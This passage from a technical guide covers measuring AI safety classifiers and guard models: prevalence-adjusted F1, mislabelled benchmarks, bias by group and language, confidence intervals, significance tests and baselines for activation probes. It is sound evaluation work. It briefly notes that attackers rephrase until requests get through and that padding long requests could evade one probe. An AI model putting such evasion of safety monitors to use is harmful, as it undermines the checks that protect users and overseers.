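| A: precision | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| A: harmful-class F1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

Both classifiers are the same in every column. Only the share of harmful messages differs, and it takes B's F1 from excellent to almost nothing. (Macro F1 stops falling near 0.5 because the safe class still scores close to 1.)

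F1 scores from test sets with different class shares are therefore not comparable. Even the ranking of the two classifiers depends on the share of harmful messages. B has the higher F1 when that share is above about 4.6%, and A does when it is below, so two research groups could test the same pair correctly and recommend different classifiers.

An operator can also use the formula to set a target FPR. If one message in a thousand is harmful and the operator wants half of all flags to be correct, the ratio of recall to FPR (r/f) must be 999. At a recall of 0.90, this requires an FPR of 0.09%, about one thirty-fourth of B's.

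Published results can be converted in the same way. Ovalle and colleagues tested guard models on 1,479 harmful and 1,716 safe requests, so 46% were harmful. They report each model's F1 and its number of false alarms, and recall follows from those two figures. Here are three of the models at their default settings, with F1 recalculated for traffic that is 1% harmful:

| | F1 in the test | Recall | FPR | F1 at 1% harmful |
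|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 91% | 11.6% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 87% | 8.6% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 76.5% | 65% | 4.8% | 20% |

The order reverses completely, but Iris Content Guard comes last only because its default threshold is too low for such traffic. When the threshold is raised until the model flags at most 5% of safe requests, it still catches 78.6% of harmful ones, which gives an F1 of about 23% at a prevalence of 1%. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B stays at about 20% under the same limit. An operator who expects few harmful requests should recalculate the scores and then choose new thresholds before comparing models.

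### When recall and FPR change too

The conversion assumes that both the harmful and the harmless messages in real traffic are like those in the test. This assumption often fails because recall and FPR are averages over different kinds of message, and the mix in real traffic differs from the mix in the test.

Kramár and colleagues measure the FPR on ordinary prompts separately from the FPR on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the ordinary prompts and 15% of the security questions. If the security questions make up 1% of harmless traffic, the overall FPR is about 0.6%. If they make up 10%, as they might at a company that sells security software, the overall FPR is about 2%, roughly three times as high.

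Recall varies with the mix of harms. At the 5% limit, Iris Content Guard caught 88.3% of requests for help with isolating or controlling another person, but only 61.1% of requests about chemical weapons. The benchmark contains roughly 90 to 160 harmful requests in each of its 14 categories, so the classifier's overall recall of 78.6% applies to a service where all these harms are about equally common. In real chatbot logs, sexual content can be more than a hundred times as common as self-harm.

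Test sets also tend to contain cases chosen for their difficulty. The safe requests in Ovalle and colleagues' benchmark include a "gray area" layer, so FPR on everyday traffic may be well below 11.6%. Recall, however, can fall after launch, because attackers try new phrasings until one gets through.

Refusal rates can change in deployment even when the test set consists of real conversations. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic set the thresholds of two detection systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, but one was almost twice the other, although the two systems had been equally strict on WildChat.

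An operator can at least watch for such changes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests an alarm meant to go off when the traffic reaching a classifier stops resembling earlier traffic. In 800 test runs with four classifiers, the alarm went off after the change in 91.5% of cases. It also went off in 5.6% of comparison runs where nothing had changed. The detection rate ranged from 87.0% with a DeBERTa classifier to 95.0% with Llama Guard. When such an alarm goes off, the old test may no longer apply, but the operator still needs newly labelled messages to find out whether recall has dropped.

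### Filtering, balancing and reweighting a test set

Researchers can change the class shares of a test set after collecting it. They can duplicate cases from the smaller class, but weighting is simpler and involves no chance. If a test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages but the traffic is 1% harmful, each harmless message counts 99 times. B's three false alarms in such a test then count as 297, and its precision falls from 0.97 to 0.23, which is the estimate for real traffic. But each additional false alarm also counts 99 times, so a little bad luck in the test changes the result a great deal.

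Before balancing their public benchmarks, Ovalle and colleagues removed items whose labels conflicted with their own policy. On requests, a different classifier scores highest in each of the three resulting versions.

| Mean F1 on requests | Original | Filtered | Filtered and balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 0.819 | 0.874 | 0.906 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.779 | 0.942 | 0.935 |
| Iris Content Guard | 0.816 | 0.941 | 0.949 |

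Two of the compared models, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did the filtering. Its purpose is sensible, because a model that follows one policy should not lose points for disagreeing with another. But it removed the 16% of requests where both models disagreed with the original label, mostly ones that both would otherwise have got wrong. GLM's mean rose by 0.16 and Shieldstral's by 0.055, and GLM narrowly leads Iris Content Guard only in the filtered results. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that these results depend on the two models' decisions, and publish the unfiltered ones for that reason.

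Balancing had its largest effect on the OpenAI Moderation benchmark, where 26% of the filtered requests are harmful. Iris Content Guard rose from fourth, with an F1 of 0.873, to first, with 0.936. These two scores imply an estimated recall of about 95% and an FPR of about 8%. For DeepSeek, which led before balancing, the estimates are about 87% and 2%. The two models differ in the same way as B and A, and balancing favours the one that flags more. Most real traffic contains less than 26% harm, so balancing moves the benchmark further from real use. At a prevalence of 1%, the estimated F1 scores would be about 0.2 for Iris Content Guard and 0.4 for DeepSeek.

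The share of harmful examples in the training data is a separate choice. Chu and colleagues compared two versions of their Taiwanese guard model, one trained on data that was 7.18% harmful and the other on data that was half harmful. On a test set of 133 harmful and 532 harmless prompts, the first caught 125 harmful prompts with one false alarm, and the second caught 128 with five. Their F1 scores were almost the same, 0.965 and 0.962. At a prevalence of 1%, however, they would be 0.88 and 0.67, because false alarms would make up a much larger share of the flagged prompts.

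Chu and colleagues conclude that training on natural proportions helps to control false alarms. That may be right, but the version trained on natural proportions also had more harmless examples, about 15,100 compared with about 1,170 in the balanced version. Both had about 1,170 harmful examples. The improvement could come from the additional harmless examples, whatever the proportions. A difference of four false alarms is also weak evidence for either explanation.

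#### Weighting failures by how often they would occur

Yu and colleagues apply the same idea to benchmarks of whether language models refuse harmful requests. They multiply a model's failure rate in each category by the share of WildChat queries in that category:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of sexual requests and 84.8% of requests about violence or extremism, which looks similar. Weighted by prevalence, the failures come to about 115 and 12 per 10,000 queries. For hate and self-harm, they come to less than one each. (The table in the paper's main text swaps the refusal rates for sexual content and violence. The appendix has them the right way round.)

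This method preserves the ranking of models within one category, because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. The ranking can change once the categories are added up, although the researchers write that the method preserves it. Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4% of the whole benchmark and Haiku refused 82.7%. But over the four weighted categories, Opus would fail on about 200 queries in 10,000 and Haiku on about 128, mainly because Opus refused fewer sexual requests.

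Whether that makes Opus less safe depends on how bad those answers are, which the formula does not measure. Yu and colleagues stress that how often answers occur does not show how severe they are, and that WildChat is not a representative sample of users. The formula also assumes that a model refuses real queries as often as it refuses benchmark prompts on the same subject.

As an alternative, the paper suggests sampling benchmark prompts in proportion to real use. This would be very wasteful for rare harms, because a benchmark of 10,000 prompts would contain only five about self-harm. It is usually better to test each category with plenty of prompts and then weight the results by each category's share of real use.

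### What the flag rate on live traffic reveals

A live system produces no true labels, but its operator can always count the flags. The share of traffic that a classifier flags is

flag rate = πr + (1 − π)f

When harm is much rarer than flags, the first term is negligible and 1 − π is almost 1, so the flag rate is close to the FPR. At a prevalence of 1%, B flags 3.9% of messages, which overstates its FPR of 3.03% by more than a quarter. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it flags 3.12%, which overstates the FPR by only 3%.

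Cunningham and colleagues' final system, which screens for weapons-related requests, flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's traffic over a month. If one query in 100,000 were such a request and the system caught them all, its false positive rate (FPR) would be 0.049%, practically the same as the flag rate. If three in 10,000 were such requests and it still caught them all, its FPR would be 0.02%. An operator who doesn't know the prevalence can therefore treat the flag rate as a ceiling on the FPR.

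The paper compares the 0.05% rate with 0.38% for an earlier published system. The improvement is smaller in the researchers' own comparison, where a system of the earlier design had a rate of 0.073%. Two of their intermediate designs had lower rates than the final system (0.038% and 0.036%), but the final system costs less and resists attacks better.

The system uses little compute because it checks traffic in two stages. A lightweight activation probe first flags about 5.5% of traffic and passes it to a larger classifier. Fewer than one in a hundred of these flagged exchanges ends in a refusal. Flagging so many exchanges that do not end in a refusal would be intolerable if each flag blocked a user, but here each flag only uses some extra computation.

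The flag rate alone doesn't show recall, since a classifier that flags nothing has a flag rate of 0% but misses every harmful message. Estimating recall on live traffic requires labeling messages the classifier passed as well as those it flagged. A simple random sample would contain very few harmful messages, so it is more efficient to sample the passed and flagged messages separately and weight each group's results by its size.

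*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a worked example from a neighbouring field, used a classifier to find which security rules in instruction files for coding agents have a matching built-in control. Annotators labelled 60 items from each of three groups formed by the classifier, and each label stood for 63.18, 12.10 or 2.40 items, depending on the group's size. The weighted recall was 1.00 and the precision 0.35. The classifier estimated that 16.6% of rules had a control, while the strict human standard gave 4.4%.

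Such an estimate is also fragile where the weights are large, since one missed case in the largest group would have counted as 63. In the running example, an operator who labels 500 of the 9,610 messages that B passed would find about half a miss on average, so they will most likely find none or one.

### Wrong labels

All of these calculations treat the test labels as correct. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how Astroware's developers re-examined 1,420 apparent errors that their guard model made on English benchmarks. They judged that the label was wrong in 731 cases and the model in 648, and that the other 41 were ambiguous. They found that 77% of the apparent misses were mislabelled, compared with 3% of the apparent false alarms. The prompts they considered wrongly labelled harmful included a request for twenty paraphrases of "I hate you" and a request for a joke about men.

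With those labels corrected, the smaller version's miss rate falls from 9.5% to 3.1% and its F1 rises from 0.909 to 0.953. The examples are convincing, and cautious annotators may plausibly label too much as harmful. But the developers judged their own model's errors by their own policy, and they examined only the cases where the model and the label disagreed. If many harmless prompts are labeled harmful, the model must have flagged some of them too, and those false alarms still count as correct detections. The report calls its corrected figures conservative, but reviewing only apparent errors can only improve a score. A fairer check would have independent annotators relabel a random sample of all cases without seeing the model's answers.

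Wrong labels distort precision most when positives are rare. B flags 390 of the 10,000 messages, 90 of which are labeled harmful. If 30 of the 300 flagged messages labeled harmless are actually harmful, only 0.3% of all labels are wrong, but B's true precision is 0.31 instead of 0.23. If instead 30 of the 90 labeled harmful are actually harmless, its true precision is 0.15. In a balanced test of the same size, B would flag about 4,650 messages, and 30 wrong labels among them would change its precision by less than one percentage point.

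Measured recall falls even when labelling mistakes are unrelated to what B flags. If annotators mark a random 50 of the 9,900 harmless messages as harmful, the test set appears to contain 150 harmful messages. B flags only one or two of the extra 50, so its measured recall drops from 0.90 to 0.61. About five in six of its apparent misses would be labelling mistakes, not far from the 77% that HaloGuard's developers found.

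Labels this accurate are hard to get. For their training data, Ovalle and colleagues used a jury of language models, which agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests. If 1% of traffic is harmful, disagreement on 12% of messages would affect 12 times as many messages as there are harmful ones. It therefore makes sense to focus most of the labelling on flagged and borderline messages, with several annotators for each, as long as a random sample of the rest is labelled the same way.

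### Scores by identity group and language

A good overall score can hide a group for which the classifier works badly. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, introduced a widely applicable way to look for such groups. Toxicity classifiers had learned to treat words such as "gay" as signs of toxicity, because people so often use them in attacks. The researchers compare comments that mention a group (the subgroup) with all other comments (the background), using three versions of AUROC:

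- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and harmless comments within the subgroup.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with harmless subgroup comments. A low value means false alarms for the subgroup.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic subgroup comments. A low value means misses for the subgroup.

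Two versions of the toxicity classifier in Google's Perspective API were tested on 77,000 artificial sentences. For sentences containing "homosexual", the older version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98, so it separated toxic from harmless sentences almost perfectly within the group. But its BPSN AUC was 0.43, which means a harmless sentence with that word usually scored higher than a toxic sentence without it. No single threshold could have worked both for sentences with the word and for those without it. The newer version, which the developers had trained to reduce this bias, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91. On real comments, it improved mainly on short ones, where the developers had added most of the new training data, and much less over comments of all lengths.

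These metrics do not depend on prevalence, which matters because prevalence differs between groups. In Borkan and colleagues' set of 1.8 million real comments, 8.0% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28.4% of those mentioning homosexuality. If B had the same recall and FPR on both, its precision would be 0.72 overall and 0.92 for the subgroup. Comparing precision or F1 would then make B look better on comments about gay people, although both its error rates are the same.

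AUC can also miss a shift in one group's scores. If all harmless comments about a group score higher than other harmless comments but still below the toxic ones, all three AUCs stay high. Borkan and colleagues therefore added the average equality gap, which compares harmless comments with harmless ones and toxic with toxic. In the newer version, harmless sentences containing "bisexual" scored above other harmless sentences in about 91% of comparisons, even though the BPSN AUC was 0.99. Such a shift causes false alarms if the threshold is too low, but does no harm if it is well chosen.

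Language is another dividing line. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports an F1 of 86.1% for the smaller model in a multilingual test. The breakdown is less reassuring:

| Languages | FPR | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 87.1% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% | 89.8% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 86.4% |
| Arabic, Persian, Urdu | 22.9% | 2.0% | 85.9% |
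| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 66.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 66.2% |

In Hindi, Tamil and the other Indic languages, the model flags about two thirds of safe prompts. Its F1 is 66%, but flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 60%, since the figures in the table are consistent only if about 43% of the test prompts are harmful. In traffic that is 1% harmful, a flag on an Indic prompt would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 1.4%.

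The report's text compares these FPRs with an English rate of 4.3%, which comes from a different set of benchmarks, and concludes that every other group does much worse than English. The English rate in the report's own table is 22.1%. The East Asian and Arabic-script groups have about the same rate as that, and only the Indic and Southeast Asian groups have clearly higher ones.

The developers blame the many false alarms on thin training data, saying that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups had the smallest shares of harmful examples. But in their own breakdown, 28.7% of the Indic examples and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian ones were harmful, compared with 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. A lack of varied harmless examples seems a likelier cause, and the developers propose adding more of these for the Indic languages.

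Even a single language can be too broad a group. In Chu and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of 133 harmful Taiwanese prompts. About 69% of the missed prompts used a mock-question format from Taiwanese internet slang that presents an insult or hateful wish as an innocent question. This may partly reflect the data, since nearly half of the harmful examples were post titles from one discussion board. An operator in Taiwan would still learn more from those 133 prompts than from a high average score for Mandarin.

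## Measuring uncertainty when there are few harmful examples

B's recall of 0.90 comes from 100 harmful messages, and another 100 from the same traffic would probably give a slightly different figure. A confidence interval shows how large such differences are likely to be. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in about 95% of samples.

### Recall depends on the number of harmful messages

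Anglin (2026) points out in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that the sample size for recall is the number of positives, not the number of texts in the test. For precision, it is the number of flags. B's test has 10,000 messages, but 9,900 of them are negatives, which provide no information about its recall.

Anglin recommends the Wilson interval, among others, for metrics of this kind. If a classifier catches x of n harmful messages, the 95% interval is

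(x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

| | Count | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 100 harmful messages | 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Recall, 20 harmful messages | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| B's precision | 90 of 390 | 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.28 |
| B's FPR | 300 of 9,900 | 3.0% | 2.7% to 3.4% |

With only 20 harmful messages in the test set, the classifier's true miss rate might be anywhere from 3% to 30%. Adding 90,000 harmless messages would not narrow that range.

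The textbook 95% interval for recall, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable with so few harmful examples. If a classifier catches 18 of 20, the interval runs from 0.77 to 1.03, but recall can't exceed 1. If it catches all 20, the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that recall is certain to be perfect. The Wilson interval for 20 of 20 is 0.84 to 1.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the textbook method for confidence intervals when a language model test has many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that many tests are too small for it. In their simulations with 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The two papers largely agree about large tests, but a large safety test can still have only 20 harmful examples, and recall is calculated from those alone. The Wilson interval is just as easy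 to compute and works with either many examples or few.

### Showing that false alarms are rare

If the true FPR is 0.1%, the chance that a classifier flags none of n harmless messages is 0.999ⁿ. This drops below 5% at about 3,000 messages, so a team needs roughly that many with no flags to show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.1%. More generally, if the classifier flags none of n messages, the 95% upper limit on the FPR is about 3/n. If it flags one, the team needs about 4,700 messages to show that the FPR is below 0.1%.

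In Alfano and colleagues' test on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the language model GLM-5.3 Flash flagged none. The standard error they calculated by resampling those sessions was also zero, since every resample of sessions without flags has no flags either. They warn that this does not mean zero risk, and give 0.12% as the upper end of the Wilson interval. (The 3/n rule gives 0.09% because it allows a 5% chance of error at the upper end, while a two-sided interval allows 2.5%.)

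### Comparing two classifiers on the same messages

Researchers often leave out significance tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) found that 117 of 180 experimental papers at a 2017 conference reported none.

F1 is not a simple proportion, so the Wilson formula does not apply to it. The usual method for a difference in F1 or macro F1 is the paired bootstrap:

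1. Run both classifiers on the same test messages and record the true label and both verdicts for each.
2. Draw a new set of the same size at random from these messages, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute F1 for both classifiers on this new set and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the differences and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

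Both classifiers must get the same draw each time. A draw with many difficult messages then lowers both scores, and much of the effect cancels out in the difference. In an example of Miller's where two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (The paper gives the reduction as a third, but its own figures work out to a half.)

A's F1 is 0.23 higher than B's. If B flags everything that A flags, as it would if they were the same model at two thresholds, the interval for this difference is about 0.16 to 0.31. With a tenth of the data, and therefore only 10 harmful messages, the interval would extend down to zero.

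Published leads are usually much smaller. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) presents a text classification method and compares its macro F1 with the second-best method's in six tests. The new method was ahead in all six, but in three the interval for its lead included zero. One of those three leads was 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 1.2.

The bootstrap becomes unreliable when the test set has few positives, because it can only resample those few. Anglin simulated data with 10% positives and found that, with 30 to 100 texts, the 95% intervals for F1 rarely contained the true value even 90% of the time. Adding one invented case to each cell of the confusion matrix before resampling largely solved the problem. Bowyer and colleagues also add one to each cell, but then draw possible confusion matrices from a Dirichlet distribution instead of resampling the cases. For A, their method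 gives an interval of roughly 0.08 on either side of its F1 of 0.60.

#### When McNemar's test applies

McNemar's test compares two classifiers when both have judged the same cases and each verdict is either right or wrong. It uses only the cases where exactly one of them is right. If the classifiers are equally good, each such case is like a coin toss. With b cases that only the first gets right and c that only the second gets right, the exact p-value is

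p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c), summed from i = 0 to the smaller of b and c

where C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of b + c.

Suppose a test set has 20 harmful messages, and one classifier catches five that the other misses, while the other catches one that the first misses. Their recall differs by 20 percentage points, but the two-sided exact McNemar test gives p = 2 × (1 + 6)/64 = 0.22. If the second classifier caught none that the first missed, p would still be 0.06. A difference in recall therefore cannot be significant at the customary 0.05 level unless the classifiers disagree on at least six harmful messages.

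*Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, used the exact test because its comparisons often involved few disagreements. The median was 18, and 20 of the 114 comparisons had fewer than 10. With so few disagreements, a bootstrap can make a difference look stable when it comes from only a handful of cases that point the same way.

Running McNemar's test on all 10,000 messages would compare accuracy. If B flags everything that A flags, only A is right on 260 messages and only B is right on 30, so the test would strongly favour A for the same reason that accuracy does. Running the test separately on harmful and harmless messages compares recall and FPR, respectively. McNemar's test cannot assess a difference in F1.

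### Messages that belong together

All these methods assume independent cases. Messages from one conversation share a user, a topic and often a trick, so a classifier that misses one is likely to miss the next. Suppose the 100 harmful messages come from 20 conversations with five each. Anglin gives an approximate formula for the resulting loss of information, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (messages per conversation − 1)

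Here ρ is the share of the variation in the classifier's success that comes from differences between conversations. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3, and the 100 messages provide about as much information as 33 independent ones. The interval for a recall of 0.90 widens from 0.83–0.94 to about 0.75–0.96.

When messages within a conversation are similar, a bootstrap can account for this by drawing whole conversations with all their messages. Drawing single messages would treat five near-copies as five separate pieces of evidence. Anglin also tested drawing conversations (or authors) first and then messages within each. With 20 authors and about 30 texts each, this two-stage method's 95% intervals contained the true value 94.7% of the time, compared with 91.7% when each author's texts stayed fixed. With about three texts per author, keeping each author's texts fixed was accurate enough and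 gave narrower intervals.

The same applies to any group of related cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) asks each question in several wordings and resamples whole questions rather than individual wordings. One of Kramár and colleagues' test sets applies a list of known jailbreaks to every prompt in a set of attacks, so it contains far fewer independent requests than prompts. Ignoring the grouping can make the standard error much too small. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping and 0.44 without it.

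### F1 across cross-validation folds

When harmful examples are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation to test on all of them. They split the data into equal parts, called folds, and test on each fold a classifier trained on the others. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, show that this leaves several ways to compute F1. Their example is a real text classification task with 1% positives:

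| Fold | Positives | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 24% | 100% | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 38% | 75% | 50% |
| All | 15 | 14 | 19 | | | |

The average of the four folds' F1 scores is 69%. Averaging precision and recall across the folds and computing F1 from those averages gives 73%. Adding up the counts from all four folds and computing F1 once gives 2 × 14 / (2 × 14 + 19 + 1) = 58%. The first two figures are higher because they give the perfect first fold as much weight as the third, which contains 13 of the 19 false alarms.

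Forman and Scholz simulated a million cross-validations of a classifier whose true F1 they knew. Of the methods they compared, only computing F1 from counts pooled across the folds was almost unbiased. The choice of method matters most when positives are rare, partly because a classifier may then flag nothing in a fold. This happened in one of the four folds in their second example, where pooling gave an F1 of 77%. Averaging the folds' F1 scores gave 67% when that fold was counted as zero and 89% when it was left out.

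Accuracy does not have this problem when the folds are of equal size, because the average and the pooled figure are then identical, as Raschka explains in *How can the F1-score help with dealing with class imbalance?*. AUROC, unlike F1, should be calculated for each fold and then averaged, because each fold has its own trained classifier, and a score of 0.7 from one may mean something different from 0.7 from another. In one of Forman and Scholz's tests, the average AUROC over four folds was 92%, but ranking all the scores together gave 80%.

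### Spread that the interval leaves out

A bootstrap over test messages estimates how much the results might have varied with a different sample of messages. It keeps the trained classifier and its threshold fixed, so it misses any variation from those two sources.

*Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compared two ways of adapting language models on two data sets, and neither McNemar's test nor a paired bootstrap found a significant difference. Both tests used predictions from a single seed, the number that sets the random values training starts from. On one data set, three of one model's four training runs failed, with an F1 below 0.5, and the reported average excluded them. Those failures would matter more than the p-value to a team that trains this model only once.

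Kramár and colleagues trained each probe with 100 seeds. Choosing the seed that did best on validation data instead of the median seed lowered the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, though the typical gain was only 0.3. For comparison, their selected probe trailed Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.6 points. A bootstrap over the seeds could not reliably distinguish their three best designs.

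A classifier's results can vary even without retraining. *From Confusion to Clarity* reran its classifier for the significance tests, and the new results differed from the main ones by up to 1.8 points. A 1.8-point difference is larger than five of the six leads being tested.

The threshold is uncertain too, since a team sets it on a limited number of harmless cases. At the threshold for Alfano and colleagues' 1% limit, the Iris probe flagged 38 of 3,846 validation traces. That count is compatible with a true rate between about 0.7% and 1.4%, even if later traffic is exactly like the validation data. With a 0.1% limit, the threshold would have depended on just three traces. To include this uncertainty in the interval, a team can also resample the validation data and choose a new threshold in each bootstrap round.

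An average over several data sets can have a narrow interval and still hide opposite results. An attention probe from Kramár and colleagues flagged none of the very long harmless prompts but missed 88% of the very long attacks. Another design missed 0.4% of those attacks but flagged 7.8% of the harmless prompts. The attention probe had the lower weighted error (3.53% against 5.35%), but an attacker could have evaded it by padding the request.

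Counting how many tests each model wins is no safer. In an invented example from Miller, one model leads by 2.5 points on a test of 5,000 questions, and the other leads by about 3 points on two smaller tests. Only the first lead is statistically significant. The models may still differ on the smaller tests, where the confidence intervals include a lead of 6 or 7 points.

### Planning the test set

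How many harmful examples a test needs depends on how precise the answer must be. For a single classifier, Anglin lists the number of positives required for a 95% interval of a given width:

| Expected recall | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 0.95 | 31 | 93 | 314 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many positives. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a random sample would need about 14,500 messages to include 145 positives, and at 0.05% it would need 290,000.

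To compare two classifiers, a team should first decide on the smallest difference in recall that would change its choice. Miller's sample-size formula, applied to harmful messages that each classifier either catches or misses, becomes

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

where n is the number of harmful messages, δ is the smallest difference that matters and d is the share of harmful messages on which the classifiers disagree. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the 5% significance level. If the classifiers disagree on 15% of harmful messages and a difference of 5 points matters, the test needs about 460 of them. If only a difference of 10 points matters and they disagree on 20%, about 150 are enough. A small pilot can supply a rough value for d. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can do similar calculations and also corrects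 p-values when a team compares many pairs of models.

### Correcting for over-sampled harm

Because random sampling finds so few positives, teams usually seek out extra ones. They don't know the true labels before annotation, so they tend to over-sample messages that a classifier or keyword filter has flagged. This biases even recall, because the sample over-represents harmful messages that are easy to detect.

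Weighting each labelled message by 1 divided by its probability of selection corrects the recall estimate. Suppose annotators label all 390 messages that B flagged and a random tenth of the 9,610 it passed. They find 90 harmful messages among the flagged ones and one among the passed ones. Without weights, estimated recall is 90/91, or 0.99. The one miss has a weight of ten, so the corrected estimate is 90/100, or 0.90.

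The corrected estimate is much less certain than one based on 100 harmful messages labelled individually. If B had missed 53 harmful messages, a sample of a tenth of the passed messages would still have a 2.6% chance of containing at most one of them, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 0.63 to 0.99. A bootstrap should resample the flagged and passed messages separately and apply the weights in every round, but an exact calculation like this one is safer when the sample contains only one miss.

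Labelling more of the passed messages that scored just below the threshold usually narrows this range, because misses are more common there and each one then has a smaller weight.

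## Choosing baselines for a fair test of an interpretability method

A baseline is a simpler or established method that a new method has to beat on the same data. A confidence interval can show that the new method performs better, but that result means little if the baseline was poorly chosen. Interpretability papers make several different claims about their classifiers, and each claim needs its own baseline.

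Suppose researchers train a classifier on the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features. It separates harmful from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.95. They could claim any of the following:

| Claim | Baseline | What it means if the baseline does equally well |
|---|---|---|
| The label can be predicted from the activations | Always guessing the larger class, and a classifier that sees only word counts | The classifier may only be recognising vocabulary |
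| The SAE adds something | A probe trained on the raw activations | The SAE is an unnecessary step |
| The features that the SAE learned matter | An SAE with random parts | Almost any large set of features would have worked |
| The classifier is worth deploying | A prompted or fine-tuned language model | The choice depends on cost and on any other benefits |

### Guessing and counting words

Guessing the larger class usually means always answering "safe", as in the running example. On XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, this guess is right 56% of the time.

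The usual text-only baseline is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which turns each text into a list of numbers, one per word. In its simplest form, the number is

count of the word in the text × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

In a collection of 10,000 messages, a word that occurs in all of them has a weight of log(1) = 0, and a word that occurs in only ten has a weight of log(1,000) = 6.9. A logistic regression then learns how strongly each word suggests harm. It adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability.

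A word-count baseline is hard to beat when harmful and harmless prompts use different words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which word counts detected malicious requests as well as probes did. XSTest is harder for this baseline because its safe prompts were written to contain alarming words. For example, it pairs a safe question about how to kill a Python process with an unsafe one about how to kill a person.

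Tsatsos trained probes on four language models and tested them on types of XSTest prompt left out of training. The probes had AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931, while the best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of characters instead of whole words, had 0.728. The lead was smaller on OR-Bench, a benchmark by other researchers, where the probes had AUROCs between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text-only classifier had 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. A large lead over a text-only classifier on one data set is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects harm and not just alarming language.

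### A probe on the raw activations

A linear probe multiplies each activation value by a learned weight and adds up the results. An SAE computes its features from the same activations, so it can't add information that they lack, but it could make the information easier to learn from. If one feature corresponds to "asks for a weapon", a classifier might need only a few examples to find it, whereas a probe on the raw activations has to learn thousands of weights. Comparing the SAE classifier with that probe tests whether this happens.

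The raw probe should be a good one. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes "prompted probing", which adds an instruction about the task after the user's message and then reads the activations. Tillman and Mossing found in 2025 that such instructions improve safety monitoring on unfamiliar kinds of data. If researchers add an instruction for the SAE classifier, they should also add it for the raw probe.

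### A language model doing the same job

An operator could also ask a language model whether a message is harmful, or fine-tune one on labelled examples. The comparison with these baselines should cover computation as well as accuracy. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that their probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models, prompted or fine-tuned, while using roughly a millionth of the computation. This is a strong result for an operator who monitors every conversation.

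The comparison should also be fair to the language model. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), activation probes outperformed both guard models and much larger language models, including GPT-4o mini. But the researchers note that they had not fine-tuned the large models for this kind of data or put much work into the prompt. The result shows that a trained probe can beat a language model that hasn't been fine-tuned for the task, which is useful to know if an operator has no time for fine-tuning. The probe might not win if both were trained on the same labelled examples, and GPT-4o mini is now far behind current models.

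### Conditions for a fair comparison

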